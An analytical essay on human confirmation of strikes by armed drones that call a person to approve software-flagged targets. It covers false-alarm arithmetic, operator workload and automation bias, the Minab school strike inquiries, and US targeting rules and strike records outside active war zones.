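The figures in this example are illustrative and don't describe a real weapon. Suppose 100 drones each examine 200 objects a day, mostly vehicles, or 20,000 in total. If one object in 1,000 is a lawful target, the drones see 20 targets and 19,980 other objects. Suppose also that their software finds 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other objects.

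The drones will make 18 correct calls and about 200 false alarms, so only about 8 percent of their calls are right. The software correctly ignores 99 percent of the ordinary objects it sees, but these objects are so common that the remaining 1 percent outnumber the targets.

If the person approves 95 percent of the correct calls and 5 percent of the false alarms, about 27 strikes go ahead, 17 on lawful targets and 10 on something else. A more careful person who approves only 1 percent of the false alarms would approve about 19 strikes, 2 of them wrong.

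Without anyone to check, the same drones would make 18 right strikes and 200 wrong ones a day, so even the less careful person prevents 95 percent of the mistakes. But 10 wrong strikes a day is still about 300 a month. The example also ignores civilians near a real target, whom a person might notice when the software did not.

### Which assumptions matter most

The number of wrong strikes for each right one is the product of three ratios:

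- other objects to targets, here 999 to 1
- the software's rate of false alarms to its rate of finding targets, here 0.01 to 0.90
- the person's rate of approving false alarms to the rate of approving correct calls, here 0.05 to 0.95

Multiplying them gives about 0.58 wrong strikes for every right one, which means about 37 percent of all strikes are wrong. The table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column assumes that each call takes three minutes and that one person is on duty day and night.

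| Change to the example | Calls a day | Right strikes | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong | Time the person is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 218 | 17 | 10 | 37% | 45% |
| 1 object in 10,000 is a target | 202 | 2 | 10 | 85% | 42% |
| 1 object in 100 is a target | 378 | 171 | 10 | 5.5% | 79% |
| Software wrongly flags 0.1% | 38 | 17 | 1 | 5.5% | 8% |
| Software finds 99% of targets | 220 | 19 | 10 | 35% | 46% |
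| Person approves 1% of false alarms | 218 | 17 | 2 | 10% | 45% |
| Person approves 20% of false alarms | 218 | 17 | 40 | 70% | 45% |

Better detection of targets hardly changes the share of strikes that are wrong. That share depends much more on how rare targets are, how often the software raises false alarms, and how carefully the person checks each call. Reducing false alarms helps most, because it also removes more than 80 percent of the calls and gives the person more time for each of the rest.

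The number of wrong strikes barely depends on how many targets there are. If the drones watched roads with no lawful targets, they would still make 200 calls a day, and the person would still wrongly approve 10 of them. For each lawful target they hit, the drones therefore put bystanders at much greater risk on a quiet road than on one full of military traffic.

The 5 percent figure is also easy to underestimate, because it covers only objects that already looked enough like a launcher to fool the software. A test on ordinary traffic would make the person seem better than they are. Suppose one false alarm in ten, or 20 in all, looks exactly like a launcher in the picture, for example a lorry with a crane or an inflatable decoy. The person would approve about 95 percent of those 20, the same share as for real launchers. Even if they approved only 1 percent of the other false alarms, they would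 approve about 21 strikes on false alarms and 17 on real launchers.

### Waiting for an answer

Three minutes is enough to watch a clip, check a map for friendly troops and perhaps ask for another picture. At that rate, the 218 calls take almost 11 hours a day. Four or five people working eight-hour shifts could keep one desk open around the clock, though the drones would still need ground staff.

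A desk that is idle for more than half the day can still keep callers waiting, since calls do not arrive at even intervals. The simplest queue model assumes that they come at random, that the time each one takes varies widely around the average, and that one person handles them in order. The average wait is then the busy share of the day divided by the idle share, multiplied by the average handling time:

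0.454 ÷ 0.546 × 3 minutes ≈ 2.5 minutes

Nearly one call in five would wait more than five minutes. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour would travel 2.5 kilometres during the average wait, before anyone has looked at the call.

Doubling the fleet to 200 drones keeps the desk busy 91 percent of the time and raises the average wait to about half an hour. The wait grows nearly 12-fold because the desk has little idle time left to catch up. The original 100 drones would cause the same wait if all their calls came during 12 hours of daylight. If every call took exactly three minutes, the waits would be half as long, but calls about confusing objects will take longer than others.

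A second person sharing the queue would cut the wait for 200 drones to about 47 seconds. If the one person on duty instead spent an average of one minute on each call rather than three, the wait would fall to 26 seconds with no extra staff. A unit under pressure is likely to choose the quicker check, because a commander would see the shorter delay at once, while the extra mistakes from rushing might take weeks to come to light, if they ever did.

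Researchers who study human control of robots estimate how many machines one person can handle by comparing how long a robot can be left alone with how long a person needs to deal with it, as *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) explains. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for drone fleets, calls this measure "fan-out". In the worked example, each drone needs three minutes of attention about every 11 hours, so one person could in theory handle about 220 drones. But at 200, drones that call already wait half an hour, and at 220 the queue would grow without end, so a real unit would have to stay well below its fan-out.

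### Experiments with many drones

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has tested much larger teams than any unit is known to command in combat. Its OFFSET programme considered groups of up to 250 air and ground robots. In its field studies, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly rose above the threshold for overload, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for coordinating drones. Supervising a whole team differs from answering one drone at a time, so the result does not transfer directly, but it suggests that peaks in workload could overwhelm a person whose average load looked manageable.

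American civil rules are much stricter. Without a waiver, one person may not be pilot in command or visual observer for more than one small drone at a time. Those rules deal with flight safety, which a drone that calls a human to confirm targets would leave to its autopilot.

Sudden changes in workload may be a problem in themselves. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watch seven-second clips of a flock of drones moving across a map. One drone vanishes partway through each clip, and the viewer has to name its colour from four options and rate the mental effort from 1 to 7. The researchers vary the size of the flock from clip to clip because they expect performance to depend partly on the size of the previous flock. The equivalent for a call-home operator would be a quiet night followed by a dozen calls in ten minutes. The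 experiment measures how well people keep track of many moving objects, a task that call-home drones leave to software, so it is a better guide to supervising a swarm than to judging a picture.

The person also has to make sense of a new scene on each call. *FleetScape* notes that operators often have to piece a situation together from separate camera feeds, data panels and maps, and work out in their heads which way a drone is facing. Someone who answers calls from 100 drones would do this for a different stretch of road each time, and would spend part of the three minutes finding out where the drone is.

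### Long watches and sudden calls

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for Britain's Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. He had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a clock face in small steps, and report when it made a double step. They missed noticeably more of the double steps after the first half hour.

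A call-home drone takes over this kind of watching, which is an advantage over having a pilot stare at an empty road. But in an eight-hour shift with the example's numbers, the person answering would take about 73 calls, of which six would be correct. They would refuse about 64, often several in a row, and still have to look at the next one properly.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe something similar among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing code and stop to ask for permission. After many requests, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiment, and a programmer approving a request has much less at stake than a soldier. Most calls in the drone example are false alarms, so a tired person might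 just as easily fall into the habit of refusing.

Better software would bring back some of the old difficulty. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of ordinary objects, the person would take about 13 calls a shift, or one every 38 minutes. They would have time to think, but each call would interrupt whatever else they were doing, and they would know little about the area beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training them to notice fatigue and building pauses into the software to make people think. All three would reduce the number of calls one person could take.

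### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, can lead a person to act on a wrong alert or fail to act because no alert came. With a call-home drone, a wrong alert can result in a mistaken strike. A missing alert can also matter, for example if a person assumes that a road is clear because the drone has not called. In the worked example, the software misses two of the 20 targets each day, and nobody is looking for them.

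In the most relevant recent experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point tried to identify a military target in a hypothetical task in May 2025. After answering, they received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task earlier.

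The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm. This is encouraging, since cadets are the people most likely to go on to supervise such systems. The researchers think military training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The experiment was also much easier than the real job. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, for a small amount of course credit, and more than half of the cadets invited did not complete it. Participants did not have to answer dozens of calls during a night shift or decide before a launcher moved out of view.

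The experiment also differed in that the cadets made up their own minds before they saw any advice, whereas a call-home drone sends its label with or before the picture. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its decision before forming their own. A designer could copy the experiment's order by sending the picture first, asking the person what it shows and then revealing the label. This would take a few seconds, though the person would still know that the software had found something worth a call.

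Other research suggests that expertise helps. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online volunteers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. When experts did show the bias on their own tasks, the evidence for it was much weaker. A trained analyst who looks at vehicles every day should therefore do better than the average participant in such research, at least if the unit allows enough time.

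More accurate software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues quote an earlier review which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its quality varied. In the worked example, cutting the software's false alarms from 200 to 20 a day reduces wrong strikes from 10 to 1, if the person stays as careful. If the person came to trust the software and approved half of the false alarms, there would again be 10 wrong strikes a day. That would be a large lapse, a tenfold rise in the share of false alarms approved, but a person who has seen the software be right all week has less reason to look closely.

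People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Replacing the crew with the software might have saved the passengers. Requiring a human to check software does not guarantee a better result.

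*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 100 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Pairs did better than either alone when the human was the stronger partner, and worse when the AI was, so adding a person does not always help. But nobody could examine 20,000 objects a day by hand, so a fleet of call-home drones cannot rely on people alone. Compared with the software alone, the person in the example prevents most of the wrong strikes, because people can still tell many of the false alarms from launchers. That advantage would shrink if the software became better than people at judging the pictures it sent.

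### The rubber-stamp objection

Supporters of call-home drones can argue that people keep control over killing because a person has to approve each strike. For this to be true, the person needs enough time to judge the request, some information that does not depend on the machine's own judgment, the freedom to refuse, and the skill to tell a target from something else. Critics say that when these are missing, the approval is a formality and the software in effect makes the decision.

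Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a hearing of a congressional human rights commission on 16 September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time to stop it. Bode and Watts have the same concern about loitering munitions, whose operators approve strikes on targets that the system has picked out. They argue that the technology may make human control "more nominal than meaningful", but admit that public information is too limited to show how good the control is in practice.

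The most quoted figures for how long operators take to approve a strike are about Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to suggest people as targets. Early press reports said that operators had only seconds to decide. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the targeting errors reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If so, giving each operator more time would not have solved the problem by itself. With call-home drones, the time an operator has depends as much on how many requests are waiting as on the target. A unit with 200 drones and one person on duty could comply with a rule that someone approve every strike and still leave that person about a minute for each.

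The person confirming a target has only the information the drone sends. The drone's software chooses when to call, which image to show and how to label the target, so the person can catch only mistakes that are visible in the image. A second person looking at the same image would probably make the same mistakes, since a lorry that looks like a launcher to one will look like one to the other. If each approved 5 percent of false alarms and their mistakes were independent, one false alarm in 400 would get past both, but the real share would probably be higher. A radar track, a report from troops nearby or an earlier picture of the same place would help more than a second viewer.

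**Freedom to refuse.** If an operator refuses a strike and the launcher escapes and fires an hour later, everyone can see the result, whereas a wrong approval may leave no evidence because an expendable drone destroys its camera when it hits. This gives operators a reason to approve. But Kahn and colleagues note that, according to research on blame, people usually judge harmful action more severely than harmful inaction, which gives operators a reason to refuse. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on the unit. Operators who had to explain every refusal to a commander, but no approvals, would soon notice that approving was easier.

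To confirm a target competently, a person has to know what launchers look like and what ordinary traffic looks like in that area. A Reaper crew learns this by watching roads for hundreds of hours. Someone who sees only the objects that software has flagged never gets that practice. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to a 1983 observation by the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operators are to step in. Bode and Watts want states to publish how they train the people who operate loitering munitions.

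### How people checked the target in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Two official inquiries have looked at how the target was checked, and their findings bear directly on what human approval is worth. The strike does not show how a drone that calls a human to confirm targets would behave, because the weapons were not drones and people selected the target as well as approving it.

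The Pentagon began its own inquiry in March and has not published the report. In October officials were planning to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) repeats a New York Times report of a preliminary finding that officers had worked out the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

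Officials involved in the inquiry gave Bloomberg a fuller account, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The site was still listed as a military facility when it was entered into Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, although satellite images had shown new construction there for almost a decade. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The administration had demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to settle the list, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

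Some staff expected Maven to warn them if the information about a target was old or inconsistent. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this, and Palantir, which makes the software, said it was not responsible for the underlying data. This resembles the kind of automation bias in which people fail to act because no alert comes. The staff may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that a person or a system had checked the information.

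Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut the team at Central Command, which carried out the attack, from ten people to one. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not required. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran worked from outside the American military, using satellite images, video and interviews. In September 2026 it concluded that the United States had failed to update its databases or to confirm that the building, a school, was a military objective, and that this "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The school's murals, signs and playground areas were visible before the attack. The mission's standard was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court would require.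 Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the report could have made its case more convincingly.

Both inquiries blame the failure to check old information against what was on the ground. The target passed through several stages of human review, but the reviewers had little chance of catching an error in a record they all relied on, and adding another approver who read the same record would not have changed this. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* likewise says that people with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones.

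A call-home drone would avoid one of these failures because it sends a current picture. A person who saw a courtyard with painted walls might have refused to confirm the target. But the drone's commander still has to choose the patrol area from maps and databases, and a picture of a vehicle in a courtyard may not show that the courtyard belongs to a school. The person confirming the target would also need a map of schools and hospitals, and someone would have to keep it up to date.

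Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The function would help only if staff kept checking the intelligence themselves and did not again assume that the software would warn them.

### Hours of video or one clip

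A Reaper crew that has followed a car since morning may know who got into it and where it stopped. Analysts have watched the same video, and the crew can wait if a child walks into view. Someone who receives a ten-second clip from an unattended drone has none of this background and must judge a vehicle by its shape and surroundings, a few minutes after judging a different one somewhere else.

Long observation is most useful when the target is a person, whose status depends on what they do. A missile launcher looks much the same all day, so one good picture may be enough to identify it. Long observation still matters for civilians nearby, because a crew that had watched a village for six hours might know that a building was full of families, while someone shown ten seconds of video might see only its roof.

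Watching for hours does not guarantee a correct judgment. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military mistook their car for a threat. Drones had followed the driver for about eight hours that day, and the people watching had come to see ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. An Air Force review later named confirmation bias as one of the causes. Someone who saw only the final minute would not have formed that theory, but might well have accepted it from a label on the clip.

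A call-home drone could narrow the gap by storing its video and sending earlier footage on request. On the fast link described earlier, a ten-second clip takes eight seconds to send, so ten minutes of footage would take eight minutes, and the person would then need time to watch it. This might be worthwhile for a parked vehicle, but a moving one would probably be gone. A drone that had switched off its camera to save power would have no earlier footage to send.

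### Replies to the objection

Even a poor check prevents harm if the same drones would otherwise fly without one, which is one answer to the critics. In the worked example, a hurried person who approved half of the 200 false alarms a day would still stop 100 wrong strikes. But a commander may have agreed to use the software only because a person would confirm its targets. The right comparison is then with no drones, and the confirmation step has helped to cause the other 100 wrong strikes each day.

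Wilson and colleagues draw a similar argument from Ben Green, who studied government algorithms in civilian life. Green argues that requiring human oversight can let agencies adopt flawed software and avoid blame for the damage. The same could happen with weapons if officials treated human confirmation as a reason to test the software less.

Defenders can also say that time, information, freedom and competence are within a commander's control. A unit could add a second desk, limit the number of drones per person, show the picture before the label and stop asking people to justify refusals. These measures are practical, but most of them slow the answer or need more staff, and a force buys call-home drones largely to save staff. The extra staff would still be few compared with those a Reaper patrol needs. Staffing four desks around the clock for the hundred drones would take about 20 people,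 and with four people on duty, almost no call would have to wait.

No one can tell from a unit's refusal rate alone whether its people are checking. In the worked example, a conscientious person refuses about 88 percent of calls because most are false alarms. With much better software, the same person might approve nearly all calls. To find out whether a high approval rate comes from good software or careless checking, a unit could mix recorded pictures of known false alarms into the real calls, set up so that approving one cannot fire a weapon, and count how many its people approve. Airport security staff get similar tests, in which a computer adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

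A hundred test calls would usually be enough to distinguish a person who approves 1 percent of false alarms from one who approves 5 percent. At ten calls a day, the test would take ten days and add about 5 percent to the number of calls. The pictures would have to come from the area where the drones fly and include the objects that fool the software most often, or the test would make the person look more accurate than they are. It could not measure how people behave when a real launcher is about to escape, but it would give commanders a figure for how often the person approves false alarms, which is the most important assumption about the human check.

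## Armed patrols over places not at war

In the earlier examples, a missile launcher on a road was a lawful target, as it usually is in a war. In a country at peace, the person who answers the drone's call might identify the launcher correctly, see that nobody else is near it and still have no right to approve the strike.

### Which law applies

International humanitarian law allows an army to attack enemy soldiers and people who fight for an armed group at any time, even while they sleep or drive home, unless they have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. An army may target civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. But this law applies only during an armed conflict, and a conflict with an armed group exists only if the group is organised and the violence goes well beyond riots or isolated attacks.

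Outside armed conflict, human rights law governs killing by the state, and it allows deliberate killing only as a last resort to stop an imminent threat to life. A police officer may shoot a gunman who is about to fire at a hostage, but may not shoot the same man in bed the next morning for what he did the day before.

A drone that calls a human to confirm targets recognises types of object, which suits humanitarian law better than human rights law. In a war, humanitarian law lets an army attack a launcher because of the type of object it is. Outside war, human rights law requires killing to be justified by what the person is about to do, and a single picture from a roadside seldom shows that.

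The United Nations Charter forbids using force on another state's territory unless that state consents, the Security Council authorises it or the attacker is acting in self-defence. The United States claims it may also strike armed groups in a state that is unwilling or unable to deal with them, but many lawyers dispute this. Even when one of these justifications applies, each killing must be lawful in itself. A government's consent, for example, does not allow a foreign drone to kill a suspect whom the government's own police could not lawfully shoot.

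Lawyers disagree most about the geographic limits of a war with an armed group. The United States has long held that its conflict with al-Qaeda and allied groups can extend to their members in other countries. Critics reply that human rights law applies to a member who is far from any fighting, so a strike that would be lawful on the American view would be an unlawful killing on theirs.

### What can change while a drone waits

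When a drone patrols for a week, events elsewhere can change its legal position after launch.

| Event after launch | What it can change | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| The target drives across a border | The next country may not have consented and may have no armed conflict | The drone, if it checks its position against a map |
| A peace agreement ends the war | The army may no longer attack fighters on sight | Commanders and the public |
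| The host government withdraws its consent | The flight itself may violate the country's sovereignty | Diplomats |
| The target leaves the armed group | He may have become a civilian | Perhaps an informant |
| Police become able to arrest the target | Outside a war, killing is no longer the last resort | Local police |

A drone's own data would show that it had crossed a border, but not whether the government there had consented. Consent can also end abruptly. In early 2026, Somalia's government annulled all its agreements with the United Arab Emirates and closed its airspace to Emirati military aircraft, according to Anews' *US-UAE covert drone strikes in Somalia reportedly killed civilians* (2026). An Emirati drone waiting beside a Somali road that day would have lost whatever permission it had, even if nothing on the road had changed.

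A commander can recall the drone if the link works. If the link fails, only a time limit set before launch will end the patrol. With a two-day limit, the drone's instructions are never more than two days out of date. The person who answers the drone's call can account for what has happened since launch, such as a border change, a new treaty or an arrest, but only if somebody tells them about it.

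### American rules from 2013 to 2026

American officials use "outside areas of active hostilities" for places where the United States uses force but does not consider itself to be fighting a sustained war. Presidents have set stricter rules for strikes there than humanitarian law requires, and their successors have replaced those rules.

The approval process was slow even before these rules existed. For strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, seven decision-makers, including the president, had to agree, and a single objection stopped the strike, according to a leaked military study described in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Two independent kinds of intelligence had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved group. A picture from a call-home drone would count as one of the two.

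President Obama approved the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* in May 2013. A named person could be a target only if his activities posed "a continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons". Officials also needed near certainty that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt. Capture had to be infeasible at the time, local authorities had to be unable or unwilling to act, and there had to be no other reasonable option.

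The head of the agency that wanted to strike could approve a named person as a target if the other senior officials agreed and the president knew. If the officials disagreed, or the target was American, the president decided. Officials reviewed the names every year. Agencies could also seek approval for targets other than named people, such as vehicle bombs and explosives stores.

The White House's public summary, *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force*, added that not every terrorist poses a continuing, imminent threat and that men of military age near a target are not automatically combatants.

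The word "continuing" lets a threat count as "imminent" for much longer. The gunman in the police example is an imminent threat for seconds, but officials could regard a man on the 2013 list as one for the year between reviews. A Justice Department paper that leaked in 2013 argued that an imminent threat did not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future.

Donald Trump replaced these rules with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Officials could now approve a strike on any lawful target in a group that was fighting the United States or posed a continuing, imminent threat, without finding that the person posed such a threat. The president approved plans that could cover a "persistent campaign", and each plan set out who could approve strikes. The government has blacked out the passage on how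 sure officials must be that the intended target is present. The rules still required near certainty that strikes would not harm non-combatants.

Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led American special operations in Africa at the time, said the burden of proof "changed dramatically", according to *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia* (Turse, 2026), a harshly critical article. Small Wars Journal's *Somalia's Endless War* (2026) explains that the government also designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in 2017, which applied war-zone targeting rules there without a declaration of war. In *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill*, the American Civil Liberties Union saw more continuity, calling the rules largely an extension of the legal reasoning that earlier governments had used.

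In October 2022, President Biden resumed approving each target by name under the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. Each approval lasted until the next annual review. A strike on anyone else required an exception, which the president could write into the plan for a whole country. The host government had to consent unless the strike had another basis in international law. The memorandum applied everywhere except Iraq and Syria, according to Kokotakis (2023).

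According to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), Trump rescinded the 2022 rules on 30 January 2025 and restored those of 2017. The next month Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to choose targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they no longer needed case-by-case approval from Washington. A senior defence official told CBS News that this could weaken armed groups faster but increased the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

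| Rules | Who approves a strike | Who must pose the threat | Certainty that the target is present | Certainty that no non-combatant will be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Agency head if senior officials agree, otherwise the president | The person, or a target such as a vehicle bomb | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| 2017 | Whoever the president's plan names | The group | Secret | Near certainty |
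| 2022 | The president, name by name, with exceptions | The person | Partly secret | Near certainty |
| 2025 | Commanders, with less control from Washington | The group | Secret | Near certainty in the restored text |

The White House reported in early 2026 that the restored rules had been the framework for such strikes since January 2025. Hegseth's directive is not public, and CBS News could not establish whether it kept the older safeguards. The standard for non-combatants therefore remains in the written rules, but outsiders have little way to check whether commanders meet it. Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American operations on the continent, stopped publishing casualty estimates in spring 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). AFRICOM called the pause temporary but had not resumed publishing estimates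 by December 2026.

The published rules neither mention nor forbid unattended search. The 2013 and 2022 versions required each plan to list the kinds of aircraft or weapon an agency might use, and an agency could have added a call-home drone to that list. But the 2013 version also required agencies to use all reasonably available resources to establish who the target was. An agency could hardly meet that requirement with a ten-second clip if it had a Reaper crew free to watch the man for a day.

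### The record of strikes

**Somalia.** AFRICOM counted 16 strikes in 2022, 18 in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 124 in 2025 (Sampson 2026, *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year*). By 1 December 2026 it had announced 104 more, according to the campaign site Antiwar.com (DeCamp 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). The 228 strikes since the start of 2025 exceed the 219 of Trump's whole first term. The increase followed the change of rules, but the White House also wanted a more aggressive campaign, so the rules alone may not explain it. A later section discusses whether unattended patrols would lead to more strikes.

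Estimates of civilian deaths differ widely. The group Airwars estimates that American forces have killed between 92 and 167 civilians in Somalia since 2007, Common Dreams reports. Turse writes that the US military has admitted to six. The think tank New America attributed 6 to 31 civilian deaths to the first-term strikes, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025).

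AFRICOM no longer identifies the aircraft it uses in strikes. AFRICOM's *U.S. Forces Conduct Strike Targeting al-Shabaab* (2026), a typical announcement, gives a date, a rough location and a statement that AFRICOM will not release details about units and assets. Drones have carried out some of the strikes. In April 2018, one killed a woman and her four-year-old daughter as they fled from a car it had already hit. Turse reports that the military's inquiry found an inexperienced team and strong signs of confirmation bias, but concluded that the strike had complied with the rules.

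**Pakistan.** The CIA's drone campaign began in June 2004. It reached 430 strikes by 2018, according to the encyclopaedia article *American drone strikes in Pakistan*, which lists the Reaper among the aircraft. The article gives independent counts of civilian deaths from the Long War Journal (158), New America (245 to 303) and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (424 to 969). Zenko (2014) averaged the three trackers' figures up to June 2014 and got 371 strikes and 2,878 deaths, 376 of them civilian.

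These counts differ because all three trackers depend largely on news reports about a dangerous area. Researchers at Columbia Law School blamed much of the uncertainty on the American government's reluctance to release information. The New Republic's *Drone Strikes Kill Innocent People* notes that the militants have also exaggerated civilian deaths and denied the loss of commanders.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures suggest that civilian deaths became much rarer. It estimated that 474 to 881 of the 2,562 to 3,325 people killed by September 2012 were civilians, or roughly a fifth to a quarter (reproduced in Malik, 2012). For 2014, it reported 25 strikes that killed 114 to 183 people, at most two of them civilians. The near-certainty standard introduced in 2013 could explain the drop, but so could other changes in the campaign.

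The Bureau estimated that drone strikes from 2009 to 2015 killed 124 civilians in Yemen, 256 in Pakistan and fewer than ten in Somalia, according to Common Dreams (2016). That total is three to six times the American government's figure of 64 to 116 civilians killed by its strikes outside war zones in those years.

The Yemeni group Mwatana examined 12 American attacks between January 2017 and January 2019 and found that they had killed at least 38 civilians, 13 of them children. In the spring of 2025, the United States used aircraft and ships in a much larger campaign against the Houthi movement. Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilian deaths from that campaign, and the Yemen Data Project counted at least 238, but these are not counts of deaths from drone strikes.

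Since September 2025 the United States has also attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. The attack of 30 November 2026, the 73rd it has disclosed, brought the death toll to at least 246 by the Associated Press's count and 249 by UPI's, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Southern Command, which runs the campaign, called the six people it killed that day "narco-terrorists" but did not name them or say what drugs they carried.

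The White House justifies these strikes as self-defence, and Trump has described the campaign as an armed conflict with cartels. Before the campaign, the Coast Guard and the police treated smugglers as criminals. CNN reported on a classified legal opinion that treats members of at least two dozen groups on a secret list as enemy combatants (Bertrand, 2026, *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes on three*). Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, counted 68 strikes and at least 223 deaths up to August 2026. He considers the strikes unlawful and plausibly crimes against humanity (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Boat Strikes Are Back*).

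Southern Command does not usually disclose which aircraft it uses. Ecuadorian fishermen who are suing the government allege that two armed drones from an American vessel hit their boat in March 2026 and badly burned two of the 17 crew.

### A patrol over a state that consents

Suppose Somalia's government allows American call-home drones to search the roads for al-Shabaab, the armed group it is fighting. Most lawyers would call that fighting an armed conflict, so an army may attack al-Shabaab's fighters whether or not they are about to attack anyone. American policy requires only that the group be a threat. Whether an attack is imminent therefore matters little in deciding whether to strike any one man on the road.

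The person who answers the call would mainly have to know whether the man was a fighter. Al-Shabaab's members often wear no uniform, and other Somalis carry rifles too. On 13 September 2025 an American drone fired three missiles at the car of Omar Abdullahi, a clan leader in northern Somalia. AFRICOM called him an arms dealer for al-Shabaab. A regional commander who had known him since the 1970s said he had helped lead resistance to the Islamists, according to Drop Site News' *We never feared drones until they killed Omar*. No picture of the car could have shown which account was right. The seven-person process of 2011 and 2012 would have stopped a strike if officials had known of contradictory intelligence.

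They would also need to know who had consented. Puntland, the Somali region where the Islamic State has its main base, no longer recognises the federal government. The Guardian found that Emirati drones had been striking there for almost two years with American support and the cooperation of Puntland's security forces. On 10 November 2026 a strike killed two men. A relative said they were collecting frankincense. AFRICOM denied carrying out the strike, and the Emirates did not answer the newspaper's questions, Anews reports. If the drone was Emirati, Puntland's cooperation would not replace the consent of the federal government, which had closed its airspace months earlier.

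Consent to a patrol also covers much more than consent to a strike. Nigeria agreed to the American attack on two Islamic State sites on 25 December 2025, and its officials could have asked about both beforehand. A government that accepts call-home drones for a month agrees to attacks on people neither side has yet identified. It could limit this by putting one of its own officers where the calls are answered, although that would add to the delay.

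### A patrol over a state that has not consented

The Independent's *US strikes three more alleged drug boats* reported that in late December 2025 a CIA drone struck a dock in Venezuela that the agency believed drug cartels had used. It was the first known American operation on Venezuelan soil in that campaign. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and the White House defended the strikes as collective self-defence on behalf of Israel. In both cases officials knew the target before the aircraft entered the country, though critics can dispute the justifications.

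A searching drone reverses that order. It crosses the border first, which already violates the other state's sovereignty, and any reason to use force comes later. Suppose it finds a missile launcher on a road. Armies move launchers for exercises and repairs as well as for attacks. If the state flying the drone claims self-defence against an imminent attack, the person confirming the target would have to know that the launcher was about to fire, at whom, and that only a strike would prevent it. They would also be deciding whether to risk a war, which a head of government normally decides.

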